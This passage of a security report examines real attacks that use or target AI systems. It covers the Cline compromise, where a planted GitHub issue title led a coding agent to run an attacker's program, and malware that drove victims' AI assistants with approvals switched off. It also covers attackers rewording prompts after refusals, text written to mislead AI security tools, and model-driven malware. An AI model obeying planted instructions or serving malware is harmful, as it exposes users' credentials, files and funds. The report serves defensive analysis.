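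The attacker therefore very probably got in through injection, although the evidence is circumstantial. Bargury's view of the motive is less well supported. He thinks the attacker was a bug hunter who published a harmless package as a demonstration, partly because the same account had also tested a project that New Relic, a software company, had set up for bug hunters. But a bug hunter could have proved the point by showing Cline the token, without installing software on strangers' computers.

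### Which single change would have broken the chain?

Several changes would each have prevented the release of 17 February, assuming the attacker used the route that Khan described.

| Change | How it would have stopped the release | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Let only trusted people trigger the agent | The stranger's title would not have reached it | Strangers would get no automatic reply |
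| Remove the agent's permission to run programs and edit files | The agent could not have run the attacker's program | Planted text could still distort its replies |
| Stop the release process from reusing stored files | Tampered files would not have reached the credentials | A stranger could still run programs in the triage environment |
| Publish previews under a separate identity | The stolen credentials could not have published the ordinary version | People who use previews would still be at risk |
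| Make npm refuse old-style tokens | The stolen token would have been useless | Someone inside the release process could publish from there |
| Revoke the correct token | The theft would have come to nothing | The attacker would have had about two weeks to use it first |

Khan recommended taking away the agent's permission to run programs. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested a similar restriction in *GitInject*, running attacks in real GitHub workflows on temporary projects. Restricting the agent's tools reduced successful attacks from nine out of nine to five and stopped every attempt to steal credentials. Four of the remaining attacks used planted text to make the agent overlook a problem in code it was reviewing, which requires no tools. The fifth ran up the owner's bill. The restriction also broke one of the five legitimate tasks, which needed the tools.

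For Cline, however, keeping the release process away from the shared files would probably have been the best single change. It would have protected users even if the attacker had entered the triage environment some other way, and the signs of tampering in the nightly releases are strong evidence that the attack passed through those files. The change would also slow each release by only a few minutes, according to Khan.

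GitHub has since fixed this weakness for all projects. In *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), published on 26 June, it announced that workflows which outsiders can trigger may still read the main branch's stored files but may no longer write to them. Previously, every workflow had permission to do both. GitHub describes the change as least privilege, the principle that a process should have only the permissions its task needs. The new rule would cover a triage workflow set up like Cline's even if its maintainers did not know the risk existed. Some projects will have slower builds because their workflows relied on saving files this way.

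The fifth change in the table was available before the attack. npm supports "trusted publishing", in which the registry accepts a release from a project's automated build using a credential that expires quickly, so there is no permanent token to steal. npm's documentation advises restricting the older token-based method, but Plate found that Cline had left it switched on after setting up trusted publishing, so the stolen token still worked.

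Users could also have protected themselves by waiting to install the new release. StepSecurity sells a tool that blocks new package versions for two days by default, on the grounds that companies detect most such attacks within the first day. Anyone who waited until the afternoon of the release day would have received the clean version of Cline. However, a delay also holds back urgent security fixes.

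### The model, its permissions and the unanswered report

Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline used, was partly at fault. An instruction to install unfamiliar software is out of place in the title of a bug report, and a more cautious model could have refused it. Khan does not say how many tests he ran, so "every test" may mean only a few, but the attacker needed to succeed only once.

Three other Claude models resisted all four attacks in which Isbarov and colleagues placed malicious requests in the text of issues and proposed code changes. Two of them, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, came out at about the same time as the Opus model that followed Khan's instructions, so the difference may be due to the wording or the workflow as much as to the model. The researchers ran each attack only five times, and they calculate that an attack that failed every time could still have a success rate as high as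 43%.

The same study shows that a workflow can make a model follow hostile text it would otherwise ignore. Programming agents load certain files in a project as standing instructions from its owner. If an outsider proposes a change that includes such a file, some workflows load the outsider's version before the agent starts its review. Seven of the nine models tested followed both attacks delivered this way, including several that had ignored hostile text in an ordinary request. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted. The planted file looks to the model just like one the owner wrote, so it is better to have the software that loads the file check it.

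The model's mistake was also only one way into a badly separated build. The day before it attacked Cline, the account that Bargury traced tried to break into New Relic's test project through a bug that involved no AI.

The permissions therefore mattered more than the model's mistake, and Cline was not unusual in granting them. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) searched 13,392 workflows that use AI and judged 496 of them exploitable by outsiders. In 86.5% of these, the attacker's text could enter through an issue's title or description. The paper confirmed the cases by reading the workflows, not by attacking them. Some would let an outsider do little more than mislabel an issue, but 307 could lead to commands or other tools being run.

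The companies that make the components are partly responsible. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 ready-made AI components for GitHub workflows and found that only 21 had a setting to control who could trigger them. The component Cline used was among the better ones in this respect, but Cline had configured it so that anyone could trigger it. GitHub had also let low-trust workflows write to files that high-trust workflows would later use.

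The most damaging failure was Cline's response to the report. Khan first contacted Cline almost four weeks before the attacker opened the issue, and the eventual repair took half an hour. Acting on the report in that time would have closed the attacker's route. Cline called its response time "unacceptable". It missed another chance on 10 February, when it was warned that stolen credentials might still work but relied on a list that omitted the credential in question.

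The attack was already under way when Khan decided to publish, so his decision did not cause it. Publishing may well have limited the damage, because it led Cline to cancel the credentials for the editor extension. Khan's public test copy helped the attacker, according to Bargury, and a private copy would have been safer. But the project that the copy put at risk had already been told exactly what was wrong.

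Many other projects have no private way to receive such a warning. Of the 187 previously unknown flaws that Wang and colleagues chose to report first, 102 were in projects like this. The researchers asked the maintainers of those projects to set up a private channel before they would send any details. When the study appeared, 26 maintainers had replied, and 24 of the flaws had been accepted or fixed. A further 153 of the exploitable workflows had flaws that other people had already reported but nobody had repaired.

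## Intruders who use the victim's own AI tools: Nx and Binance

Cline's attacker probably got in by planting text for an AI agent to read. Other attackers already had access, for example through malware running on a programmer's computer, and used the victim's own AI tools to get further. Their requests can look exactly like those from the tool's owner.

### Malware that gave AI assistants a task

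Nx is a set of open-source tools for building and testing large JavaScript projects. Programmers download it from npm millions of times a week. On 26 August 2025 someone published malicious versions of several Nx packages, and npm removed them a few hours later.

Like the later attack on Cline, the Nx attack began with a title that a stranger wrote on GitHub. Nx had a workflow that checked the titles of proposed code changes. It inserted each title into a command without ensuring that the title would be treated only as text, so an attacker could run code by putting it in a title. The attacker used this older kind of injection, which involved no language model, to get the token that Nx used to publish on npm.

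The malware ran when someone installed an affected package. It also ran for some people who had not installed one themselves, because an Nx extension for code editors automatically fetched the newest version of Nx when the editor opened.

Most of what followed was conventional. The malware collected credentials, including those for GitHub and npm, from the places where programmers usually keep them. But it also checked whether the computer had Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q, Amazon's programming assistant. If so, it started the assistant with the usual approval requests switched off and asked it to list the locations of valuable files, such as cryptocurrency wallets and keys. Ordinary code then copied the listed files and uploaded everything to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account, where anybody could read it.

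Wiz, a cloud security company, later counted about 1,700 users whose data the malware had exposed, including more than 2,000 distinct secrets and 20,000 files. GitHub disabled the repositories the next day. By then the attackers had copied enough credentials to continue, and over the following days they made public about 6,700 private repositories from 480 accounts. They later exposed another 500 private repositories belonging to a single organisation.

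The AI assistants contributed much less to the attack than the method's novelty might suggest. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found at least one assistant on about a third of the infected systems, and the malware worked without one on the rest. The later exposure of private repositories depended on GitHub credentials that the conventional part of the malware had collected.

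Some assistants also refused the task. The attacker reworded the request several times between releases, and Wiz linked one of the changes to refusals. The refusals gave only limited protection because they kept the malware from getting the list of files, but it still had the credentials it had already found.

It is not obvious why the attacker used the victims' AI assistants. A short program can search a disk for files with familiar names and, unlike an assistant, never refuses. But an assistant can search by description, so it may find a wallet stored under an unusual name. A request in ordinary English may also be less likely to trigger security software than code that searches for passwords. However, the assistant is slower and its answers vary. The experiment cost the attacker almost nothing, because the victims were paying for the assistants.

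That also left little the AI companies could do. They could not stop the attacker by closing accounts, because the accounts belonged to the victims. They also could not rely on approval requests, which protect a user from an agent's mistakes. A program that can start the agent under the user's login can also start it with approval requests turned off.

Nx fixed its publishing process by moving to npm's trusted publishing. Cline later adopted the same system but left its older publishing method enabled.

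### Destructive instructions in the Amazon Q extension

A few weeks before the Nx attack, Amazon released an attacker's instructions in its Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code, a popular code editor. People had installed the extension nearly a million times. Amazon traced the problem to a GitHub token in its build system that had broader permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add the instructions to the extension's source code, and Amazon included them in version 1.84.0 on 17 July 2025. They told the user's Amazon Q agent to delete files from the computer and resources from the user's Amazon cloud account.

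Amazon found no harm to customers and said a syntax error had prevented the added code from running. The person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had deliberately made the code defective to embarrass Amazon over its security. In both accounts, the fault in the code protected customers, not the model's judgement or a check by Amazon before the release. Amazon cancelled the credentials, withdrew the version and published a clean one.

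If the code had worked, the model would have received a plain request to destroy its user's data, and it might well have refused. The attacker could have avoided that risk by writing a conventional program to delete the same files. As with Nx, the attacker could already put code on the victims' computers and did not need the AI agent. The serious failure was that an outsider could change an official release, as with Cline seven months later.

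Both cases differ from typical indirect prompt injection. The text came from a third party, but it reached the agent inside software that the user had installed and that could start the agent itself. Filtering web pages and email for planted instructions would not have caught it.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, in what appears to be the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Binance published an initial report on X five days later. According to AsiaOne's summary, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars), the attackers compromised two engineers' computers through a fake job interview and a malicious advertisement, then used a third engineer's computer for the theft.

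The Binance intrusion began with an advertisement in June. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems was searching online for an AI coding product and ended up with an altered installer for Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs. Binance noticed unusual activity, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's job and colleagues.

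In September they targeted another engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director contacted him through a genuine recruitment site. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist. The interviewers then had him download a coding test onto his work computer. Malware in the test ran during setup, and the computer's security software did not detect it.

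*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that on 20 October the attackers reached the AI tool through the job seeker's computer and used it to compromise the computers of two engineers who worked on Binance's wallets. One was the engineer from June. Replacing his computer had shut the attackers out for a while, but they reached him again through a colleague. On the engineer's computer they found a token with permission to deploy containers on Binance's systems.

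Nine days later the attackers logged on to the other wallet engineer's computer and used the stolen token to deploy a container. From there they ran a script against the service that signs, or authorises, transfers out of Binance's wallets. The transfers bypassed the normal withdrawal process. Within four minutes, the attackers had received 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet. Other transfers included about 18,270 bitcoin.

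Binance estimated that about $2.85 billion of the assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November and promised to bear the loss itself.

### What Binance has disclosed about the AI tool

Binance's report lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, and says that the tool helped them get from one engineer's computer to two others. The published accounts of the report don't say what the tool was, what employees used it for, what permissions it had, or what the attackers did with it. They also disagree on the number of tools, since Muncaster mentions one and EconoTimes several.

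Some coverage gives the tool a larger role than these facts support. Constantin begins by saying that the attackers used it to take control of the exchange's wallets, but according to the chronology in the same article, it helped them get into two developers' systems, and they reached the wallets later with a stolen token and a script. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026), from a small Indian outlet, is more careful and notes that the incident report does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft.

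Binance has not called the event prompt injection, and nothing it has disclosed requires that explanation. Perhaps the tool could run programs on many employees' computers. The attackers would then have used it much as earlier intruders used remote-management software, and the language model inside it might hardly have mattered. Or perhaps the tool had access to credentials or documents that helped the attackers log in elsewhere. A third possibility is that they altered something that the other engineers' assistants later read, which would make the case much closer to indirect injection.

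Binance rebuilt the tool together with its access controls, but this is only weak evidence that the tool could reach more than it should have. A company that has just lost $6.3 billion would probably rebuild anything the attackers had touched. Binance also rebuilt the wallet system, replaced the affected computers, cancelled the engineers' credentials and tokens, and extended its security scans.

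The report is preliminary, and Binance wrote it about its own failure. The company plans to invite independent experts to review the incident but has not given a date. Until they report, the safest description is that the attackers used an internal AI tool to move between computers, by a method Binance has not disclosed.

### Who was responsible, and what was new

The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a group of North Korean hackers, two days after it happened, according to CNA's *North Korea slams FBI allegations over Binance hack as 'grave' provocation* (2026). The same group stole $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025. North Korea denies involvement, and Kim Yo Jong, the sister of the country's leader, dismissed the FBI's announcement as "a trite provocation", according to Kim and Kim's *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe* (2026).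 Kim and Kim add that North Korea has denied most of the other attacks linked to it, so a denial was likely whether or not the FBI was right.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the only new element was that the AI belonged to the victim. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says none of the other steps required a model, and lists them as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software.

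This fits the published sequence. Segal may even be overstating the AI's role, since a tool that only ran commands on other people's computers would be new mainly in name. He also called the theft the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. That claim is harder to accept because the Nx malware had used victims' AI assistants 14 months earlier and led to the exposure of data from more than 2,000 accounts. The tool's importance to the attack does seem new. The Nx malware could do nearly all of its damage without an assistant, while the Binance attackers apparently needed the tool, or some substitute for it, to reach the wallet engineers.

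Segal's advice, which does not involve AI, is to run unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards, and never on a work computer. This would probably have contained the coding test. To his credit, Segal said that anyone who offers a reliable sign of a false interview is guessing, even though Cybore sells a product that looks for suspicious activity in video calls.

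He also points out that an engineer who becomes suspicious after such an interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search on a company laptop. Segal does not claim that this happened at Binance, but malware stayed on the job seeker's computer for weeks. Employers could make early reports more likely by promising in advance not to punish employees who admit to such a search.

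### Stolen authority and planted text

Suppose a thief picks up Maya's unlocked laptop and asks her email assistant when she will be away in August. The assistant checks her calendar and answers. The house-sitting firm wanted the same dates, but the assistant could respond correctly to its email by treating it as information and mentioning it in the summary. The assistant has no such option with the thief, because Maya is entitled to ask about her own holidays and might have typed the same words herself.

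Protections against planted text do little against an intruder who has taken over the user's session. A model can learn to give a web page less authority than its user, but the intruder's request appears to come from the user. A filter has no suspicious passage to find. Asking the user for approval does not help either if the intruder controls the computer that displays the question.

The Copilot links had part of this problem, because Copilot also received the attacker's question as if the user had asked it. But those attackers could obtain only what Copilot could fetch and send out. An intruder on the user's computer can often open the files and send them anywhere, even without an assistant.

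A model may still refuse if the request itself looks harmful, as some assistants did during the Nx attack. But harmful requests can be hard to tell from legitimate ones, as vendors also find when dealing with misuse, because a developer checking for exposed keys might ask for a very similar list of files.

How much an AI tool adds to an intrusion depends mainly on whether it can reach anything the intruder cannot. The assistants on Nx users' computers could read the same files as the malware, so using them only saved the attackers some searching. At Binance, the attackers started with one engineer's computer and used the tool to gain control of two more. If the tool could act on those computers and the engineer could not, it was a confused deputy in the narrower sense, like the agent that gave an employee everyone's salaries. In that case, Binance could prevent a repeat by limiting the tool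 to the permissions of whoever is using it. If the engineer already had that access, this limit would change nothing, and Binance would need to reduce what one employee's login can do.

Binance has not said which of these was the case. Two weeks before the theft, India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, issued guidance that covers some of both. According to Makhana Mornings' summary, it advises companies to give AI agents limited privileges and their own identities, restrict the network addresses the agents can contact, and log any action with serious consequences. A separate identity lets a security team see which actions came from the agent and which from the employee, and cut off the agent without locking the employee out.

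None of this would have helped once the attackers had the deployment token, because they no longer needed the AI tool. Binance had nine days in which it could have blocked the route they used by cancelling that token. Requiring a second person on a different computer to approve each new container near the signing service might also have stopped them, however they had reached the engineers' machines.

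## Malware that calls on public AI services

The Nx malware gave its requests to AI assistants that its victims had already installed. Other attackers use a public AI service through their own account or a stolen one. Some ask a chatbot to help them write malware before an attack. Others build malware that sends requests to a model while it runs on the victim's computer. An attacker can also use only the service's storage, to pass commands to infected computers and collect stolen data.

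### Help with writing malware

AI companies are best placed to observe attackers who ask chatbots for help, because the conversations take place on their servers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes hackers working for China, Iran and North Korea who used Google's Gemini to research targets, draft deceptive emails and debug code. After Gemini refused some requests, some of the hackers posed as students or as entrants in a security competition, and at least one got useful help that way. Google points out that the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant.

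Attackers can also expose themselves by asking an AI service for help. The Iranian group MuddyWater gave Gemini a script containing an encryption key and the address of the server that controlled its malware. Google used this information to disrupt the group's campaign.

Victims usually can't tell that a model helped, because they see an ordinary program or web page. COINBAIT, a set of web pages imitating a cryptocurrency exchange, was an exception. Its code was full of the chatty status messages that AI tools tend to produce, which defenders could use to recognise other copies. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concludes that COINBAIT's makers probably built it with Lovable, a service that generates applications from descriptions.

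Some criminals have relied on a model for much more of the work. Infosecurity Magazine describes one who used Claude to develop, refine and distribute several versions of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to restore them. A Chinese group consulted Gemini several days a week, but according to Google's February report, Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create tools that broke its rules.

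### LameHug and the model that wrote its commands

On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of emails that impersonated ministry officials and were meant to deliver malware that CERT-UA named LameHug. According to The Hacker News (2025), the emails came from compromised accounts and targeted executive government authorities. A week later CERT-UA published *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), which linked the campaign with medium confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group also called Fancy Bear.

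LameHug was disguised as an image generator. While the user worked through its menus, it sent task descriptions to one of Alibaba's Qwen models, hosted on Hugging Face's servers. The model returned commands, which LameHug ran without checking. Some commands collected information about the computer and its network, and others copied the user's documents. LameHug then sent everything to a server that the attackers controlled.

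MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, describes the malware as the first known to build AI directly into its attack. The model contributed little, however, because the attackers had written the requests in advance and could have put the finished commands in the program instead. As in the Nx attack, plain-English requests may have been less likely than commands to trigger security software. But the malware would fail if the model gave a bad answer or Hugging Face cut off access.

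Defenders could have seen an unfamiliar program contacting Hugging Face. The program's disguise as an image generator may have made this look less odd, since image generators have an obvious reason to contact an AI service. Its next steps were easier to recognise as an attack, because it gathered documents in one place and sent them to an outside server, as malware that doesn't use a model also does.

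### Google's five malware families

Google calls LameHug PROMPTSTEAL. Its November 2025 report lists PROMPTSTEAL with four other malware families (groups of closely related malicious programs) and classifies each as experimental or observed in operations.

| Family | What the model was for | Whose model it was | Use on victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL (LameHug) | Writing commands to collect documents and system information | One hosted by Hugging Face | Yes, in Ukraine |
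| PROMPTFLUX | Rewriting the malware to avoid antivirus software | Google's Gemini | None seen |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writing scripts to search, copy and encrypt files | A downloadable OpenAI model | None, because it was a university experiment |
| QUIETVAULT | Searching the computer for more secrets | The victim's own AI tools | Yes |
| FRUITSHELL | Nothing, but its code carried text meant to mislead a model | The security team's | Yes |

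Google's own classification gives only limited support to its claim that these programs are part of a "new operational phase of AI abuse". Three of the five had been used in operations, and only one of those, PROMPTSTEAL, called a public AI service. QUIETVAULT worked much like the Nx malware.

FRUITSHELL gave the attacker remote control of a computer without querying a model. Its code included text intended to stop AI-based security tools from recognising it. This is close to indirect prompt injection, with the security team as the victim.

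PROMPTFLUX was meant to rewrite itself. This might have helped it evade antivirus programs, which often recognise malware by fixed patterns in a file. One version was designed to have Gemini rewrite all of its code every hour. But in the samples Google first examined, the author had switched off the self-updating function, and the malware could not yet break into a computer or network. Google disabled the associated accounts and other resources. Even in a finished version, every rewritten copy would still have had to contact Gemini with a key that Google could cancel.

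Google's February report described another example, HONESTCUE, first seen in September 2025. This malware prompted Gemini to write the source code of a small program that would download and run another piece of malware. It then ran that code in memory and left no copy of the final malware on the disk for antivirus software to scan. Google could not link HONESTCUE to a known group and thought that one person or a small group with modest skills was still testing it.

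The requests that HONESTCUE sent would probably not have looked malicious on their own. Many legitimate programs, such as updaters, download a file and run it. Gemini had no information showing that this code would fetch malware, so training it to refuse openly harmful requests would do little to prevent this kind of misuse.

LameHug, PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE all sent prewritten requests. In May 2026 Google described a more flexible design called PROMPTSPY, in which a model interprets the state of the infected system and generates commands to suit it. UPI quoted Google as saying that such malware signals "a shift toward autonomous attack orchestration". Adapting to an unfamiliar computer is harder with fixed commands, so a model could add more to PROMPTSPY than it did to LameHug.

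### PromptLock, the university experiment

On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. The program prompted a model to write scripts that would work on Windows, Linux and macOS, and could decide whether to copy files off the computer or encrypt them. ESET considered it a proof of concept but said the threat was "very real".

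Two days later, ESET learned where the ransomware had come from. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues at New York University had built it to show that a model could carry out a complete ransomware attack. They called their project "Ransomware 3.0".

The researchers had uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs and shares them with security companies. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that they had not clearly marked it as academic work, and that it did not function outside their laboratory. ESET had found a working proof of concept that nobody had used in an attack. More than two months later, Google still included PromptLock in its list of AI malware, labelling it a proof of concept but not mentioning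 the university.

The mistake is a reason for caution about similar discoveries, because a program can appear on VirusTotal without ever having reached a victim. Google's samples of HONESTCUE also came from a single VirusTotal uploader, which is one reason the company suspected that a developer was testing the malware against antivirus software.

SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* notes that hackers were already using AI in extortion attacks, although PromptLock itself was only a proof of concept.

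### SesameOp and the AI service as a relay

In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders investigated an organisation where intruders had been present for several months, apparently to spy on it. The responders found a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access, and named it SesameOp. Microsoft (2025) published an analysis of the backdoor in November.

An attacker who controls a computer remotely needs a way to send it commands and receive the results. A connection to the attacker's own server may stand out, and a company that learns the server's address can block it. The SesameOp backdoor instead used OpenAI's Assistants API, which developers used to build custom AI agents. The attackers left encrypted commands there as stored messages. The backdoor collected them, ran them on the victim's computer and stored the encrypted results for the attackers to pick up.

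OpenAI confirmed from its records that the account had not used any of its models, so almost any online service that stores messages could have served the same purpose. HONESTCUE's author likewise kept malware on Discord, a chat platform. AI services have become attractive for this purpose because many organisations now expect their employees' computers to contact them.

The victim could have noticed that a program was contacting OpenAI, but could not have seen what it was sending. Microsoft gave its customers a search that lists which programs on their computers connect to OpenAI's service and on how many days. This works best where few programs have a reason to connect to it. SesameOp was harder to spot because it ran inside a Microsoft programming tool, and programmers' software often uses AI. Microsoft's investigators found it by looking for Microsoft programming tools that had loaded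 unusual components.

OpenAI could see that an account stored and retrieved messages without ever asking a model for an answer, although it could not read the encrypted messages without the attackers' keys. That pattern of use might be a useful warning sign, but a developer testing a new product could produce it too.

Attackers can also use AI services to host malicious instructions. In December 2025 Google began to see attackers doing this with the links people use to share chatbot conversations. The attackers got a chatbot to write convincing instructions for fixing a common computer problem, including a command that would install malware. They then used advertisements or other means to send people to the shared conversation, hoping that readers would trust an address belonging to a well-known AI company. Mac users who followed the instructions could install ATOMIC, which steals browser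 data, cryptocurrency wallets and documents. The attackers used ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok to host the instructions.

The user can see the warning sign in this case, which is a page asking them to paste a command into their computer. Security software may miss the installation because the user starts it. Google said it was working to block the pages and advertisements.

OpenAI could take the shared software store out of service to close the relay that Check Point later found in ChatGPT. SesameOp used a feature as intended, to store messages, so OpenAI had no comparable fault to fix. OpenAI already planned to retire the Assistants API in August 2026, but attackers can use any other feature that stores text and returns it later.

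### New capability or more speed?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) mostly describes AI as making familiar attacks faster and cheaper. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the agency considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

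Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Many involved frameworks that let an AI agent carry out much of an intrusion from the attacker's side, whereas LameHug ran on the victim's computer and made the same few requests each time. Security testers originally built these frameworks to find weaknesses with the owner's permission. One of them, Artex, was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found that none of the exploited weaknesses was new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks search more thoroughly than people and cost little to run, but they are noisy and therefore easy to detect. The agency warned that later versions might be stealthier.

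The total number of attacks may rise by less than the number that use AI, because some of these attackers might have attacked anyway with other tools. At the beginning of November, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws.

In its reports, Google has moved further towards the view that AI gives attackers new abilities. In February 2026 the company had seen no state-backed group achieve "breakthrough capabilities". The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described "industrial-scale" use of AI. Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) covered the September edition, which was mainly about attackers with few resources. According to Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google reported in November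 that a framework had exploited flaws without human input.

Vendors had already patched the flaws in that last case, so organisations that had installed the updates were safe. The case is better evidence of speed than of a new kind of attack. But an organisation that takes a month to install a patch is at much greater risk if an agent can write a working attack in a day.

The best evidence for a new ability is a discovery Google announced in May. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes it as the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The criminals planned to use it on many targets, but errors in their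 implementation probably interfered with this plan. Google reported the flaw to the maker, which released a patch.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new capability. If a model writes an attack that its user could not have written, the user has gained an ability, even if expert hackers have gained nothing. The NCSC's November post reflects both meanings, since it said the frameworks offered "no new capability" to a typical attacker but also credited them with "an uplift in capability".

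On 1 December the NCSC put more weight on new abilities. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no planted flaw for them to find. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet. This is compatible with its November findings, which concerned real attackers who mostly used cheap open models or illegally resold access. As those attackers get better models, "speed and volume" may no longer describe well what AI gives them.

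Evidence of malware that queries a model as it runs is still limited. LameHug is the clearest case of an attack on real victims, and a conventional program could have done the same work. The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that somebody will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. That forecast could come true even if a model only helped to write the malware and none ran during the attack.

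### Why most of this is misuse

Most of these cases are misuse under the criteria vendors use to distinguish misuse from flaws. The attacker writes the request, the model answers it as it would for any customer, and the harm falls on someone outside the provider's system. For example, an administrator taking inventory could have sent LameHug's request for information about a computer.

Malware's use of a public AI service becomes a security matter when the attacker uses someone else's account. Google believes that LameHug probably used stolen access tokens, so its requests would have reached Hugging Face under other people's names. According to Google's February report, criminals steal AI keys from poorly secured open-source tools and resell them, and the owners pay for the use. The model may still work as designed, but someone has broken into an account. The owner can replace the key and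 secure the tool that leaked it, and the provider can look for sudden changes in how a customer uses the service.

Some sellers also conceal which model they are using. Xanthorox was advertised on criminal forums as a private, custom-built AI for producing malware. Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, so customers' requests were going to companies they presumably wanted to avoid. Google disabled the accounts and projects it identified.

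SesameOp is harder to classify. Microsoft described it as a misuse of built-in features, not a vulnerability or misconfiguration. But OpenAI's service was carrying commands to computers that an intruder controlled, which is a security concern for the provider even if no access check failed. Because there is no flaw to patch, the remedy is to monitor for hidden traffic and close the accounts responsible.

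### What a provider can cut off

A victim can remove malware from its own computers and block an AI service on its own network, but it cannot close the attacker's account. When the provider cancels an API key, every copy of the malware that depends on that key loses access at once, including copies that the computers' owners have not noticed.

The SesameOp investigation needed both Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had the malware from the victim's network, and OpenAI could use Microsoft's findings to identify and disable the API key and the account. OpenAI could also review all of the account's activity, which no victim could see. Such records may help a provider find other victims, because each infected computer has to contact the service.

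Closing an account doesn't clean the infected computers. The intruders behind SesameOp had also installed other hidden programs that could run commands inside the network, so the organisation still had to find and remove those. An attacker can also open another account or buy another stolen key, but replacing the key in malware that is already running may be difficult if the cancelled account was the only way to reach it.

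Google also uses what it learns from such cases to improve its filters and train Gemini to refuse similar requests. This is most useful against malware like PROMPTFLUX, whose prompts openly requested ways to avoid antivirus software. Closing the account would work better against HONESTCUE.

These measures work only when the provider runs the model. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. Once someone has a copy, OpenAI cannot see the requests, cancel access or add a refusal to that copy. LameHug's Qwen model was also downloadable, so if Hugging Face blocked the stolen tokens, the attackers could run the same model on their own server.

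Malware that used the attacker's own server would be harder to hide, because companies have less reason to allow connections to an unknown address than to a popular AI service. Running the model on the victim's computer would avoid the connection, but it would require a very large download and a lot of memory, which someone might notice. Attackers who only want help writing malware can avoid both problems by running a downloaded model on their own computer before the attack, where neither an AI provider nor the victim can see them use it.

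## How often planted instructions appear on the open web

Criminals and state hackers clearly use language models in their own work. There is much less evidence that they plant instructions for other people's models to read. Apart from the Cline compromise, which ended in real downloads, most published injections have been demonstrations by researchers. In 2026 several groups searched the public web for text addressed to AI systems and found thousands of examples, but very few were attempts to steal anything.

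### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed search so far. The search used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of automatically collected web pages, and covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. A host is roughly one website, although a large site may have several.

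The researchers searched for fixed phrases because running an AI classifier on so many pages would have cost too much. They collected typical wording from earlier studies and news reports and substituted synonyms to produce 3,963 phrases. The search returned 27,860 matches, but tutorials and articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers therefore grouped similar matches and inspected examples to decide whether each text addressed a model or only discussed the subject. They confirmed that 12,075 of the matches (43%) addressed a model.

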